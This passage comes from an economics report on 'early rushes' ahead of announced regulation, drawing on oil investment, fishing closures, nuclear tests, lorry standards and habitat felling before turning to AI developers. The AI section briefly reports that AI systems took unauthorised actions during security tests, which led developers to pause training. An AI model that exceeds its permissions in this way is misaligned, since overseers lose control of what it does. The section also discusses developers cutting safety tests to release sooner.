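The results may differ partly because the studies compare different things. Adolfsen and colleagues compare each company with its own past. Bogmans and colleagues compare companies of similar size in the same region and year, without adjusting for lasting differences between individual companies. A company that has always talked a lot about carbon taxes and always invested little would therefore contribute to their result, even if the Paris agreement didn't change its behaviour. Bogmans and colleagues also find that the link between exposure and investment was no stronger after Paris than before. The 6.5 per cent figure comes from applying a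 constant relationship to growing exposure, so it is indirect evidence of how companies responded to the agreement.

### The fall in the oil price

Adolfsen and colleagues object to using other industries as a comparison group because cheap oil helps most of them. Airlines and manufacturers save on energy and may invest more, while oil companies earn less and invest less. The gap in investment would then widen even without a change in climate policy. Bogmans and colleagues estimate that halving the oil price lowers oil companies' investment by 20 per cent relative to companies in other industries, nearly as large as the effect they find for the Paris Agreement.

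A related problem affects the comparison within the industry. When the oil price rises by 10 per cent, the more exposed companies' shares gain about 4 per cent on average, compared with 6 per cent for the less exposed companies. Because the more exposed companies are less sensitive to the oil price, they might have cut investment less in the slump even without the Paris Agreement.

When Adolfsen and colleagues add the sensitivity of a company's shares to the oil price to their model, the gap in investment rises to about 40 per cent. But as they write the model, that figure appears to be for a company whose shares do not react to the oil price at all. At a sensitivity of 0.5, which is between the averages of the two groups, the same estimates imply a gap of about 18 per cent. The margin of error is wide, partly because the test covers only companies listed in the United States.

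As another check, Adolfsen and colleagues repeated their analysis as if the Paris Agreement had come in other years. Some effect should appear even for a false date, because the years that follow it include years after the real agreement. The last column below gives the result we would expect if a constant gap had opened at the start of 2016.

| Assumed year of the agreement | Estimated gap afterwards | Expected if the gap opened in 2016 |
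|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 23% | 20% |
| 2013 | 21% | 23% |
| 2014 | 25% | 27% |
| 2015 (actual) | 32% | 32% |
| 2016 | 31% | 27% |

The estimates are consistent with a gap that opened around 2016, which is evidence against the two groups having been diverging for years before then. The oil price could still explain the gap, because it fell from 2014 to 2016 and may have affected investment with a delay.

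Research on share prices suggests that the effects of the Paris Agreement are easily confused with those of sudden changes in the oil market. Investors appear to earn an extra return on the shares of polluting companies, which earlier work had linked to the agreement. *Beyond Brown Oil Shocks and Carbon Premium* (2026) finds that the agreement explains little of this return after accounting for the oil market changes.

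### Company size and talk about climate

The more exposed companies are also much larger, with median assets of about $27 billion, compared with under $7 billion for the less exposed group. Large companies attract more analysts, who ask more questions about climate change, and may find it easier to keep investing through a slump.

Adolfsen and colleagues still find a gap of about 28 per cent when they allow companies of different sizes to follow different paths over time. When they expand the sample to 282 companies, mostly by adding small ones, the gap falls to about 16 per cent. The direction of the result is fairly stable, but its size depends a good deal on which companies they include.

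It is also unclear whether the more exposed companies were the ones that expected to lose most from climate policy. The measure counts talk about physical damage and business opportunities as well as regulation, and regulation made up only a small part of it before Paris. A company that often discussed its wind farms would count as highly exposed. Adolfsen and colleagues also separate the talk by tone. They find a clear relative rise in investment among companies that spoke positively about climate change, and a smaller rise, which they cannot distinguish from zero, among those that spoke negatively. If fear of regulation had caused the rush, we would expect the larger rise among the companies that spoke negatively.

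Adolfsen and colleagues suspect that positive talk was partly greenwashing, meant to reassure investors while the companies kept drilling. They may be right, but then the measure would be a poor guide to what managers expected. Share prices support the measure better. The more exposed companies' shares did worse around the time of the agreement, which suggests investors thought these companies had more to lose.

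Bogmans and colleagues count only talk about climate policy, which is closer to what the theory requires. But the talk and the investment happen in the same year, so a manager might blame climate policy for a cut that followed from poor drilling prospects. They reply that analysts usually raise the subject, and they get a similar result when they use exposure from the previous two years to predict current exposure. The test using past exposure helps less if a company's prospects had been poor for several years.

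Both papers find their strongest effect in Europe, where companies had the most reason to expect strict policies. Bogmans and colleagues find the deepest cuts there. Adolfsen and colleagues find a relative rise there about twice as large as in North America, though the difference between the regions is not statistically clear. The regional pattern therefore does not show which interpretation is right.

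### When the rush should happen

Bogmans and colleagues treat a fall in investment after the Paris Agreement as evidence against the green paradox, while Albuquerque, Kruttli and colleagues (2024), in *Financing and the Green Paradox*, find a similar fall but treat it as evidence for the paradox.

One study covers American companies in many industries, using the emissions that each large facility must report to the government. After the Paris Agreement, companies with above-average emissions for their revenue reduced their yearly investment by 1.1 per cent of assets relative to cleaner companies. That is about a sixth of the average company's yearly investment, which was 6.9 per cent of assets.

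Their explanation is based on the cost of borrowing. Suppose a company may build a polluting plant next year, and lenders will charge it more if new climate rules arrive before then, because the rules make bankruptcy more likely. The company can save money by borrowing and spending part of the cost now. The more likely the rules are, the more it spends early, which leaves less to spend later. It is also more likely to finish the plant, so its emissions rise later. Consistent with this, Albuquerque and colleagues find that dirtier companies' emissions rose after Paris relative to those of cleaner companies. This mechanism doesn't depend on a finite resource, so it could affect cement makers as well as oil companies.

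The disagreement is partly about how to interpret the Paris Agreement. A rush should follow the agreement if it announced future rules, but precede it if companies had expected it for years and it was the moment when the risk materialised. Unless researchers choose between these interpretations in advance, almost any pattern of investment can fit the green paradox. The divestment effect also predicts a fall after 2015, and the later rise in emissions is the main reason to prefer Albuquerque and colleagues' account.

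Their second test uses the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have given free emission permits to manufacturers that spent heavily on energy. Manufacturers below the bill's threshold of 5 per cent energy intensity would have received none, so they stood to lose more. These companies increased their investment in the first quarter of 2010. Albuquerque and colleagues attribute this to plans made while the bill seemed likely to pass. But the bill's chances had started to decline by that quarter, and some companies may have resumed projects they had paused.

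### Different policies, different responses

The theory gives different predictions for a subsidy, a ban and a tax, but studies of the Paris Agreement group them together as "climate policy". *Climate policies and the extractive investments of oil and gas firms* (Le Lann, 2026) examines each kind of policy separately. It combines data on when governments tightened each one with data on where companies own oil and gas fields, and tracks the companies' spending on exploration and production.

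| Policy that became stricter or more generous | Companies affected | Change in spending on extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for renewable energy | Companies with oil and gas fields in their home country | Lasting increase |
| Commitments to phase out fossil fuel heating | Domestic companies in Europe | Large, lasting fall |
| Carbon pricing | International companies from Europe and North America | Short-lived fall |

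The first result is what Sinn would expect, and Le Lann attributes it to gaps in carbon pricing. Oil sells on a world market, so one country's subsidy should have little effect on the oil price. Sinn's argument is more plausible for gas, which is harder to transport and competes directly with wind and solar power to generate electricity.

A phase-out of gas and oil boilers permanently removes a group of customers, so the lasting fall in investment in Europe fits the divestment effect. This fall suggests that a clear commitment to end one use of fuel can discourage investment before that use ends.

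Carbon pricing works partly through the "internal carbon price", which companies add to a project's costs when deciding whether to go ahead. Le Lann's results suggest that managers raise this price when governments tighten carbon pricing, but not by enough to keep investment down. He also finds little sign that renewable subsidies draw international oil companies away from extraction, even though many of them own renewable energy businesses.

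Some of these policies were already in force. A rise in the carbon price lowers a company's profits immediately, whatever the company expects next year. Le Lann's results therefore combine reactions to current and expected policy, and only the reactions to expected policy are relevant to the green paradox.

Ryan Merrill's *Carbon Risk, the Green Paradox, and Strategic Behavior in the US Petroleum Sector* (2018) comes closest to a direct test of drilling. Most bills in the US Congress never get past the committee that first examines them, so stricter policy becomes more likely when a committee sends a climate bill to the full chamber. According to Norman and Schlenker, Merrill found that oil and gas companies then sped up their investment in wells.

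Companies could plausibly rush to drill shale wells, since a distant rule takes little value from them. But Norman and Schlenker's doubts about before-and-after comparisons apply here too, because companies may have expected the bills. Congress may also pay more attention to energy when fuel is expensive, which is when companies drill most anyway.

Even a modest increase in drilling can affect emissions for a long time, because companies keep using what they have built. *The Price of Delay* (Jean, 2026) uses data on individual oil fields to simulate a carbon tax strict enough to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. In the simulation, delaying the tax from 2016 to 2030 makes emissions from oil exceed the amount compatible with that limit by 33 per cent, or by 19 per cent if the tax rises over time. Part of the excess comes from oil produced during the delay, and part from equipment installed in those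 years that keeps producing afterwards. The simulation estimates how a delay affects emissions, but it is not evidence that companies rushed to build before a tax.

### Companies missing from the data

Investment in dollars is an imperfect measure of future extraction. When the oil price falls, drilling rigs and crews become cheaper, so a company can spend less and still drill as many wells. Adolfsen and colleagues also cannot separate investment in oil from investment in gas. Some companies may have put more money into gas because they expected climate policy to reduce demand for oil sooner than demand for gas, rather than because they were hurrying to extract fuel before the policy took effect.

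The largest gap in this evidence is state-owned producers. Both studies of fossil fuel companies include only those that publish accounts and hold earnings calls, which most state-owned producers do not do. The 117 companies in Bogmans and colleagues' data produce about 40 per cent of the world's oil, but 79 of them are in North America and only two are in the Middle East and North Africa.

Listed companies could therefore be cutting investment while the core OPEC countries, which have the most reason to hurry in Kellogg's model, speed up their sales. These countries already hold back some of their oil, so they could sell more for a time without drilling new wells, and investment data would not show the increase.

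## Early rushes ahead of rules on fishing, land and vehicles

The green paradox assumes a finite stock of fuel whose owners earn a scarcity rent. Much of what governments restrict has no such stock or rent. Manufacturers can build as many lorries as buyers order, and nobody owns the tuna in a stretch of ocean until a boat catches them. If people hurried only to protect a scarcity rent, governments could announce limits on lorries or fishing years ahead without prompting anyone to buy or fish sooner.

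People do rush to act before limits on fishing, land and vehicles take effect. An *early rush* is any activity that people bring forward because they expect a restriction on it, and it can happen without a scarcity rent. Fishing crews may use a right before they lose it, companies may buy equipment before a rule that exempts existing equipment takes effect, and landowners may destroy whatever would bring their land under a rule. Each weighs the gain from acting before the rule applies against the disadvantages of acting sooner than planned.

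### Fishing before a closure

The Phoenix Islands Protected Area covers an area of the central Pacific about the size of California, in waters controlled by the island state of Kiribati. From 2008, Kiribati banned fishing in only a small fraction of it. On 1 January 2015, it closed the whole area to commercial fishing.

McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, studied what boats did before the closure. They used Google searches to date the first public mention of a full closure to 1 September 2013, 16 months before it took effect. They used satellite tracking data to measure how many hours boats fished each day, and compared the protected area with the waters around Kiribati's two other island groups, which lie 500 to 1,000 kilometres away and have mostly the same kinds of tuna.

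Fishing in the two places followed almost the same trend until August 2013. Fishing in the protected area then rose by 130 per cent relative to the other waters, where it hardly changed, and fell to nearly zero after the closure. The extra fishing before the closure equalled what the ban prevented in its first year and a half.

A delay of 18 months is small if the ban lasts for decades. The rush could do more harm if it pushed fish stocks below the level from which they recover easily, and McDermott and colleagues point out that boats were already overfishing many of the species concerned. But the satellites recorded hours of fishing, not numbers of fish, so the study does not measure how far stocks fell. McDermott and colleagues calculate that if governments closed 30 per cent of the oceans and every announcement had the same effect, the share of the world's fisheries that are overfished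 would rise temporarily from 65 to 72 per cent. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from a single reserve.

The rush is surprising because, in theory, boats keep entering unowned waters until nobody makes a profit there, so fishing more before a closure should gain them nothing. McDermott and colleagues suggest several reasons why boats rushed anyway. They may not yet have fished the area until profits reached zero. Kiribati also sold a limited number of fishing days to some of the boats, which gave their owners a partial right to the fish. And crews who had long worked the area knew it better than outsiders. Fleets increased their fishing roughly in proportion to their earlier share, and South Korean boats fished the most both before and during the rush. This fits the idea that established crews were using an advantage that the closure would make worthless.

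### Nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium

Governments also use rights before they give them up. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a suspension of nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union accepted a week later. Talks were to begin on 31 October, so weapons laboratories had about ten weeks to test before then.

Eisenhower approved a new series of tests in Nevada that August. *Operation Hardtack II, 1958* (Ponton, Rohrer and colleagues, 1982) lists 8 explosions in September and 29 in October, including four on 30 October, the last day of the series. The Soviet Union, which had not tested since March, carried out two tests on 30 September, 17 in October and two in early November, after the agreed date.

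These counts make the American rush look larger than it was. Of the 37 explosions in Nevada, 18 were safety experiments to find out whether an accident could set off a weapon, and 11 of the other 19 had yields below one kiloton. The American tests also have no comparison group like the one for Kiribati. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the 77 American tests in 1958 partly to the coming moratorium and partly to the momentum of the arms race. The arms race could explain the high total for the year, but it doesn't easily explain why more than a third of the tests took place in October.

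The moratorium was meant to last one year but continued until 1961. In 1962, with a permanent ban on atmospheric tests in prospect, the United States carried out 96 tests, even more than in 1958. The moratorium may therefore have changed the timing of tests more than their number.

### Lorries that escape a new standard

In 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed new limits on pollution from heavy diesel engines, starting with the 2007 model year. The limits fell by 90 per cent for soot and other particles and by more than 90 per cent for nitrogen oxides. Lorries already on the road were exempt. The EPA expected the rule to add $3,230 to the price of a new lorry and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs, while manufacturers and industry analysts predicted price increases of $7,000 to $10,000.

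A haulage company that bought lorries just before the rule avoided these costs and could also expect to earn more later. In the model set out in *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018), higher lorry prices lead companies to buy fewer lorries after the rule starts. With fewer lorries on the road, freight prices rise, and owners of exempt lorries benefit without having paid for the new technology. Companies therefore buy extra lorries in advance until the added supply lowers freight prices enough to cancel the expected gain.

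To measure the rush, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins used monthly American sales of the heaviest lorries from 1991 to 2015. They adjusted for oil prices, economic growth, the time of year and each year's average sales, then looked for changes in sales that these factors did not explain around July 2007, which they treat as the start of the rule. They conclude that companies bought 31,164 extra lorries before the rule, or about two months' normal sales, and that sales fell by a similar amount afterwards.

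The total depends heavily on the number of months counted. The table multiplies the monthly estimates in the working paper, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), by the number of months in each version.

| Months counted on each side of the start date | Extra sales before | Lost sales after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,800 | 27,100 |
| 5 | 11,200 | 47,500 |
| 6 | 44,300 | 24,000 |
| 7 | 31,400 | 36,500 |
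| 8 | 32,700 | 39,400 |

Sales rose before the rule and fell after it in every version, so the evidence that a rush happened is much stronger than the evidence for its size. Oil prices swung sharply in the same months, which makes their effect hard to separate from the rule's. Adjusting for each year's average sales may also hide part of the rush, because a surge that lasted through all of 2006 would be counted as part of that year's average.

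An industry estimate is more than three times as large. NADA, the American vehicle dealers' association, cites a survey that found 104,077 extra sales in 2005 and 2006, followed by a drop of 149,272 over the next two years. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins object that several industry analyses of the rule don't adjust properly for oil prices and the state of the economy. This matters here because a recession began at the end of 2007.

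Early buying also has an environmental benefit. The extra lorries lower freight prices, so the oldest and dirtiest lorries become unprofitable and go to scrap sooner. In theory, this could outweigh the pollution from the extra lorries. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins estimate that the rush caused at most $118 million of environmental damage over the lorries' lifetimes, or about $3,800 per lorry.

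That is small beside the rule's expected benefits. The EPA predicted that the rule would prevent 8,300 deaths a year and cut annual nitrogen oxide emissions by 2.6 million tons. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compares the agency's assumptions about sales, scrapping and vehicle use with what had happened by 2022. It finds that the EPA underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. Early buying can account for only part of that figure, which also includes every other error in the forecast.

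### Felling trees before woodpeckers arrive

The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in old pine forests in the southern United States. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to kill the bird or damage its habitat, but an owner whose forest has no woodpeckers may cut it down. Because woodpeckers can fly up to 15 miles to find a new home, an owner with suitable trees may come under the law at any time. The law is already in force, but the restriction starts when a bird moves in, so the lag is not fixed.

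Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, describe the owner's choice with a simple model. It pays to fell the trees early if

chance of a restriction × loss from the restriction > cost of felling early.

Under the 1985 guidelines, protecting one woodpecker colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber. If the loss would be $100,000 and the chance of a restriction is 10 per cent, the owner gains by felling now as long as doing so costs less than $10,000. For many owners it costs far less, because southern pine grown only for timber is ready to cut after 30 to 35 years. The woodpecker prefers to nest in trees more than 70 years old, so it depends on owners who keep old pines for hunting or scenery, and the law gives these owners a reason to stop keeping them.

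Lueck and Michael tested the model on 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina, which government foresters surveyed in the mid-1980s and again about five years later. They counted the known woodpecker colonies near each plot and adjusted for the age, type and value of the trees. A plot of 50-year-old trees with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 per cent chance of being felled between the surveys. The chance was 50.9 per cent with 171 colonies nearby, the average where the birds were most common. Owners there also felled their trees at an age about three years younger than owners did where colonies were rare.

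Lueck and Michael think a few owners made large changes, rather than everyone felling slightly sooner. One owner, Ben Cone, began cutting his trees at 40 years instead of 80. The number of colonies within five miles had no statistically clear effect, perhaps because the law already prevented felling on some of the nearest plots. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also finds that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to fell their trees, and to clear the whole plot when they did.

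Lueck and Michael estimate that owners felled between 5,100 and 15,100 acres over the period to avoid the law, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. Most of this loss was in the Sandhills region, where private land had only 84 colonies in the early 1980s. The early felling could therefore have cancelled much of what the law achieved on private land there. Lueck and Michael do not claim that it did, because nobody knows how much forest the owners of those 84 colonies would have cut without the law.

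A government can cause the same response by looking for places to protect. In 2006, the US Fish and Wildlife Service told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, a small town in North Carolina, that it was mapping woodpecker habitat. According to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), residents began cutting down their mature pines so that their land wouldn't be mapped as habitat.

### How much notice to give

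A shorter lag leaves less time to rush, and McDermott and colleagues recommend that governments spend less time designing marine reserves. In 2016, the United States closed an area of the Atlantic to most commercial fishing two months after announcing it. Tuna boats fished there in those two months, although none had done so at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. But *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* finds that fishing rose just as much outside the boundary, so the boats probably came because the fishing was good. This is only weak evidence that short notice prevents a rush, because few tuna boats normally used the area in those months and the main squid and mackerel seasons fell at other times of the year.

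How much notice people need to get ahead of a rule depends on how quickly they can act. Ten weeks' notice was enough for laboratories that had weapons ready to test. In 1999, according to Lueck and Michael, North Carolina landowners responded to proposed stricter drainage rules by draining 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they normally did in a year.

Hurrying a rule can also make a rush worse. In 1998, the EPA found that engine makers had sold 1.3 million diesel engines that broke its pollution limits. In a settlement, the companies agreed to meet the 2004 standards by October 2002, 15 months early. GAO's *Air Pollution* (2004), a report by the US government's auditors, explains that most of the engine makers could not supply test engines in time for haulage companies to try them. Eight of the ten large haulage companies that GAO contacted put off buying many of the new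 engines, and most of the eight bought more lorries with old engines than they had planned. Lam and Bausell (2007) find that production of heavy lorries rose by 20 to 23 per cent in the six months before the deadline. Haulage companies avoided the new engines because they didn't trust them as well as because they cost more, and a longer trial period might have reduced the part of the rush caused by distrust.

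Short notice also leaves less time to consult the people a rule affects. McDermott told Oceana Canada that just calling for faster creation of reserves is too simplistic.

### Cut-off dates and limits during the lag

A government can keep a long delay before a rule takes effect and still remove the reward for rushing if it sets the cut-off date for exemptions on or before the day of the announcement. The European Union's 2023 deforestation law, for example, bans the sale of products such as soya, coffee and palm oil from land cleared after 31 December 2020, almost a year before the European Commission proposed the law. Farmers who cleared forest during the negotiations therefore gained no exemption. This method requires reliable records of what existed on the cut-off date, which satellites can provide for forests.

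An early cut-off date is harder to apply when people cannot yet comply. In 2001, no manufacturer could sell an engine that met the 2007 standard, so a cut-off date in that year would have stopped sales of new lorries. Regulators could instead require owners to modify lorries bought after the announcement, but Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins note that this often costs more than building a new lorry to the standard.

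A limit on activity before a rule takes effect may work where a cut-off date would not. Kiribati's limit on fishing days did not stop the rush because it covered all the country's waters together and left out boats that fish with long lines of hooks. A separate limit for the protected area, set at the level of earlier years as soon as officials began to discuss a closure, would have left crews little room to increase their fishing there.

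Regulators can also phase in a standard, as Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest, so that lorry prices don't rise sharply on a single date. In their model, companies also have no reason to buy early if a rule cuts running costs by as much as it raises the price, as a fuel economy standard might.

The government reduced what owners stood to lose from having the woodpeckers on their land. In 1992, it drafted guidelines that roughly halved the area of old pine an owner had to protect for each colony. In 1995, it introduced Safe Harbor agreements, under which owners protect the woodpeckers they already have and face no further restrictions if more arrive. Lueck and Michael (2004) find little evidence of early felling in the 1990s. The timing suggests that the changes helped, but the effects of the agreements and the smaller areas can't be separated on timing alone.

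### Complying before the deadline

Some people comply early with an expected rule, as some power stations did before the Acid Rain Program. Two of the ten haulage companies in GAO's report had bought large numbers of lorries with the cleaner engines by October 2002.

However, companies that comply early can lose customers. Four of the five engine makers in the 1998 settlement lost a combined 23 per cent of the market by September 2003. Their customers went to a manufacturer that was free to sell older engines until 2004 and to others that paid penalties or offset their extra pollution. GAO adds that other factors contributed to the loss. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins propose giving companies credits for meeting a standard early, but to persuade an engine maker, the credits would have to be worth more than the customers it expected to lose.

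## Arguments for and against a rush ahead of expected AI rules

An AI company that expects a new rule may hurry to release a system before the rule takes effect, much as haulage companies bought lorries ahead of the 2007 engine standard. Or it may decide the system is no longer worth building. Writers on AI have made parts of both arguments.

Qi (2026) comes closest to predicting a rush, arguing in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that a compulsory wait between finishing a system and releasing it would lead developers to finish sooner, with worse systems. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists fourteen ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is that a campaign would show governments how much the technology matters and so intensify competition between them. The list does not include a rush before an announced date. *How to pace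 the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that companies facing a pause might generate training data early and use it later.

On the other side, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that clear rules attract investment in AI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leaders of the largest AI companies have called the current pace too fast and said that none of them can slow down alone. If competition already pushes them that hard, expecting a rule may not speed them up much more.

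None of this is a theory of what developers do between a rule's announcement and the date it takes effect. The arguments below therefore apply the economics of fuel, fishing and lorries to AI, except where a source on AI is cited. The sums of money in the three-rule example are invented.

### Reasons to hurry

A rule may exempt existing systems. A frontier developer (a company that trains some of the most capable AI models) could then avoid compliance costs by releasing early, while later competitors would have to pay them.

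Haulage companies reasoned in the same way, but a lorry stays on the road for many years, while developers often replace an AI system within a year. An exemption for existing systems therefore gives developers little benefit unless the law treats updates as part of the old system.

Developers may also want a lead before a rule slows everyone down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that compete for a commercial prize. When they are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. By the paper's formula, a one-month head start raises a developer's chance to 35 per cent, and a one-year head start raises it to 55 per cent. If a rule froze everyone's position, each month of lead would be worth more, because rivals could no longer catch up.

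Abiri doubts that a lead in AI lasts, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. But developers in both countries were free to improve their systems then. A rule that slowed all of them equally could preserve a lead that would otherwise disappear, though one that bound only American companies would not. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

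Governments may feel the same pressure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race or pause, and finds that the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. The model does not include an announced date for new rules, but it suggests that a small gap between countries can strengthen the motive to hurry even if the resulting lead is short.

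A developer that expects limits on buying chips can also stockpile them now, but stored chips lose value quickly. CNAS, an American think tank, projected several years ago that the cost of training a system of any given ability would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or about four each year. Better chips account for part of that fall, so training on old ones soon becomes expensive by comparison. Stockpiling makes most sense for a company that expects to lose access to new chips altogether.

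Widely used systems may be harder to restrict, because the people and businesses that depend on them have reason to object to their withdrawal, as do investors. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. But release does not guarantee protection. Fortune (2026) reports that the developer Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls. Access later returned, so having many users may still protect a system against a lasting ban.

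### Reasons to expect little extra speed

Unlike the fuel owners in the green paradox, AI developers do not own a stock that runs out. A developer that trains a capable system this year can train a better one next year, often more easily because of what it learned from training the first.

AI developers cannot save unused computing time for later, as an owner can save oil by leaving it in the ground. They therefore have good reason to keep their chips busy whether or not they expect a rule. Like the owners of existing oil wells in Texas, they have little spare capacity to switch on when a rule is coming.

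Competition already gives developers strong reasons to move fast. Qi gives the example of OpenAI, whose chief executive declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after a Google system overtook ChatGPT on important tests. The company responded by moving resources away from planned products. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its systems' abilities.

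Developers do not always go as fast as they can. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused training of unreleased systems for several weeks and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, after their AI systems had taken unauthorised actions during security tests (Fortune, 2026). A company that pauses for safety has room to speed up, so an expected rule could in principle push it to go faster.

How much developers could speed up depends on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models). A developer cannot build and power a large data centre in the few months before a rule starts, so most of the extra compute for a rush would have to come from chips currently used to serve customers.

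Developers who rush also pay more for training. If costs fall at the rate CNAS projected, training a system of a given ability costs nearly 60 per cent more now than it will in four months.

An expected rule may discourage the investment that a rush needs. Data centres take years to repay their cost, so the divestment effect could apply to them as it does to power stations. Abiri expects clear rules to encourage investment, because companies then know what they may build, while uncertain liability stops them from acting. Both arguments could still imply less activity before a rule starts. If uncertainty deters companies, they may wait to invest until lawmakers settle the details.

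But developers have already committed much of the money, and an expected rule can't deter spending they already owe. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for compute worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which extend years into the future.

### Three kinds of rule

Suppose that every AI system released after a certain date will cost its developer $400 million in tests and safeguards, while earlier systems are exempt. Finishing a system early also costs money, and each further month is harder to save than the last. Let the cost of bringing a release forward by *m* months be $25 million × *m*². With both costs in millions of dollars, the developer gains by hurrying if

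25*m*² < 400, which means *m* < 4.

| Release due, months after the date | Cost of releasing just before the date | Cost avoided | Gain from hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 million | $400 million | $375 million |
| 2 | $100 million | $400 million | $300 million |
| 3 | $225 million | $400 million | $175 million |
| 4 | $400 million | $400 million | None |
| 5 | $625 million | $400 million | Loss of $225 million |
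| 6 | $900 million | $400 million | Loss of $500 million |

Developers rush only the releases due within four months after the rules take effect. If a system is due a year after the rules take effect, they keep its original schedule, because rushing it would cost $3.6 billion.

A more expensive rule lengthens this window, but less than proportionally. If the cost of complying quadrupled to $1.6 billion, the window would only double, to eight months. If the cost stayed at $400 million but developers saw only a 50 per cent chance that the rule would start on time, the expected saving would drop to $200 million and the window would shrink to 2.8 months. The formula leaves out how much notice developers get. A company can bring a release forward by three months more easily with two years' notice than with eight weeks' notice.

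Now suppose the $400 million applies to every system on the market after the date, old or new. A developer whose release is due two months after the date could spend $100 million to bring it forward, but it would still owe the $400 million, so it would have no exemption to gain by rushing. Developers would instead withdraw any older system they expected to earn less than $400 million over the rest of its life.

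Developers may again have a reason to rush if they doubt that the government will stick to the rule. Suppose they see a 25 per cent chance that lawmakers will eventually exempt popular systems already in use. Releasing early then saves an expected $100 million, which makes it worth rushing releases due within two months.

A ban on sales works differently. Take a project with $900 million still to spend that will earn $100 million a month once the system is on sale. The developer needs nine months of sales before the ban to recover that spending. With twelve months, it would earn $1.2 billion, $300 million more than it has left to spend, so it goes ahead. With only six months, it would earn $600 million, so it cancels the project.

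The ban can also cause a rush, because releasing a month earlier adds a month of sales before the ban. (This assumes that, without a ban, the system would sell for equally long whenever it came out.) If hurrying costs the same as before, the developer earns most by releasing two months earlier, which adds $200 million in sales at a cost of $100 million. A project with eight and a half months of sales ahead of it would lose $50 million without hurrying, but makes $50 million with it, so it goes ahead. A project with six months of sales ahead of it loses money either way.

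The same ban therefore speeds up projects that are nearly ready and stops those that are not, much as a future ban on oil sales would deter conventional wells more than shale wells.

Large chip contracts make developers harder to deter. Suppose $500 million of the $900 million is for chips that the developer must pay for whether or not it finishes the system. Finishing then adds only $400 million in costs, so even six months of sales, worth $600 million, justify it. This argument is weaker if the developer can rent the chips to someone else or use them for another product.

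### How much time developers could save

In the three-rule example, a developer can save four months by spending $400 million. Speeding up the research itself may be much harder.

Gan models the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Many of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan presents the results as an illustration rather than an estimate.

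In the main version, three competing developers each put half of their compute into making their systems more capable, and the period takes 18 months. If a common rule set the same share for all three to serve their joint interests, the period would take 69 months. Without such a rule, developers go faster because each wants to beat the others and takes into account only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed adds.

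That large gap concerns slowing down, and speeding up is much harder. The model assumes that a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed. It also assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so the speed that compute allows doubles every year. If *x* is the share of compute in research and *T* is the length of the period in months, the paper's equation 7 becomes

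2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

The last bracket equals 1.828. If developers raise the research share from 50 to 60 per cent, the square root is 0.913 and the right-hand side is 1 + 0.913 × 1.828 = 2.669. The period then takes 12 × log₂ 2.669 = 17.0 months. This saves only one month and cuts the share of compute that serves customers from 45 to 35 per cent.

The table gives the result for other shares. The last column applies the same equation to research that would take a year at the usual share, which might be the case if a government announced a rule twelve months ahead.

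| Share of compute in research | Length of the whole period | Time for research that usually takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22.1 months | 15.3 months |
| 50% | 18.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 60% | 17.0 months | 11.2 months |
| 75% | 15.8 months | 10.3 months |
| 95% | 14.6 months | 9.4 months |

At a research share of 95 per cent, developers stop serving customers entirely and keep only 5 per cent of their compute for safety research, yet they save less than three and a half of the 18 months. Having 20 per cent more chips throughout would save only as much time as raising the research share from 50 to 60 per cent. The saving depends on how much extra compute is assumed to speed up research, but not enough to change the conclusion. If research speed rose in proportion to compute, the move from 50 to 60 per cent would save 1.4 months.

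In Gan's model, doubling the advantage that a developer gets from being ahead leads all three developers to raise their research share to the 95 per cent limit. The period shrinks to 14.6 months, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 81 per cent. A rule that developers expected to freeze their positions could have a similar effect, but the model does not include an announced rule, so it does not show how large that effect would be. It also cannot show developers speeding up as a date approaches, because each developer chooses one research share and keeps it throughout.

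These figures apply to research that needs compute. Once a system is trained, a developer can release it sooner by cutting the remaining work, including safety tests. That may be the easiest way to save the two or three months that matter in the three-rule example.

### What a rush would cost in testing

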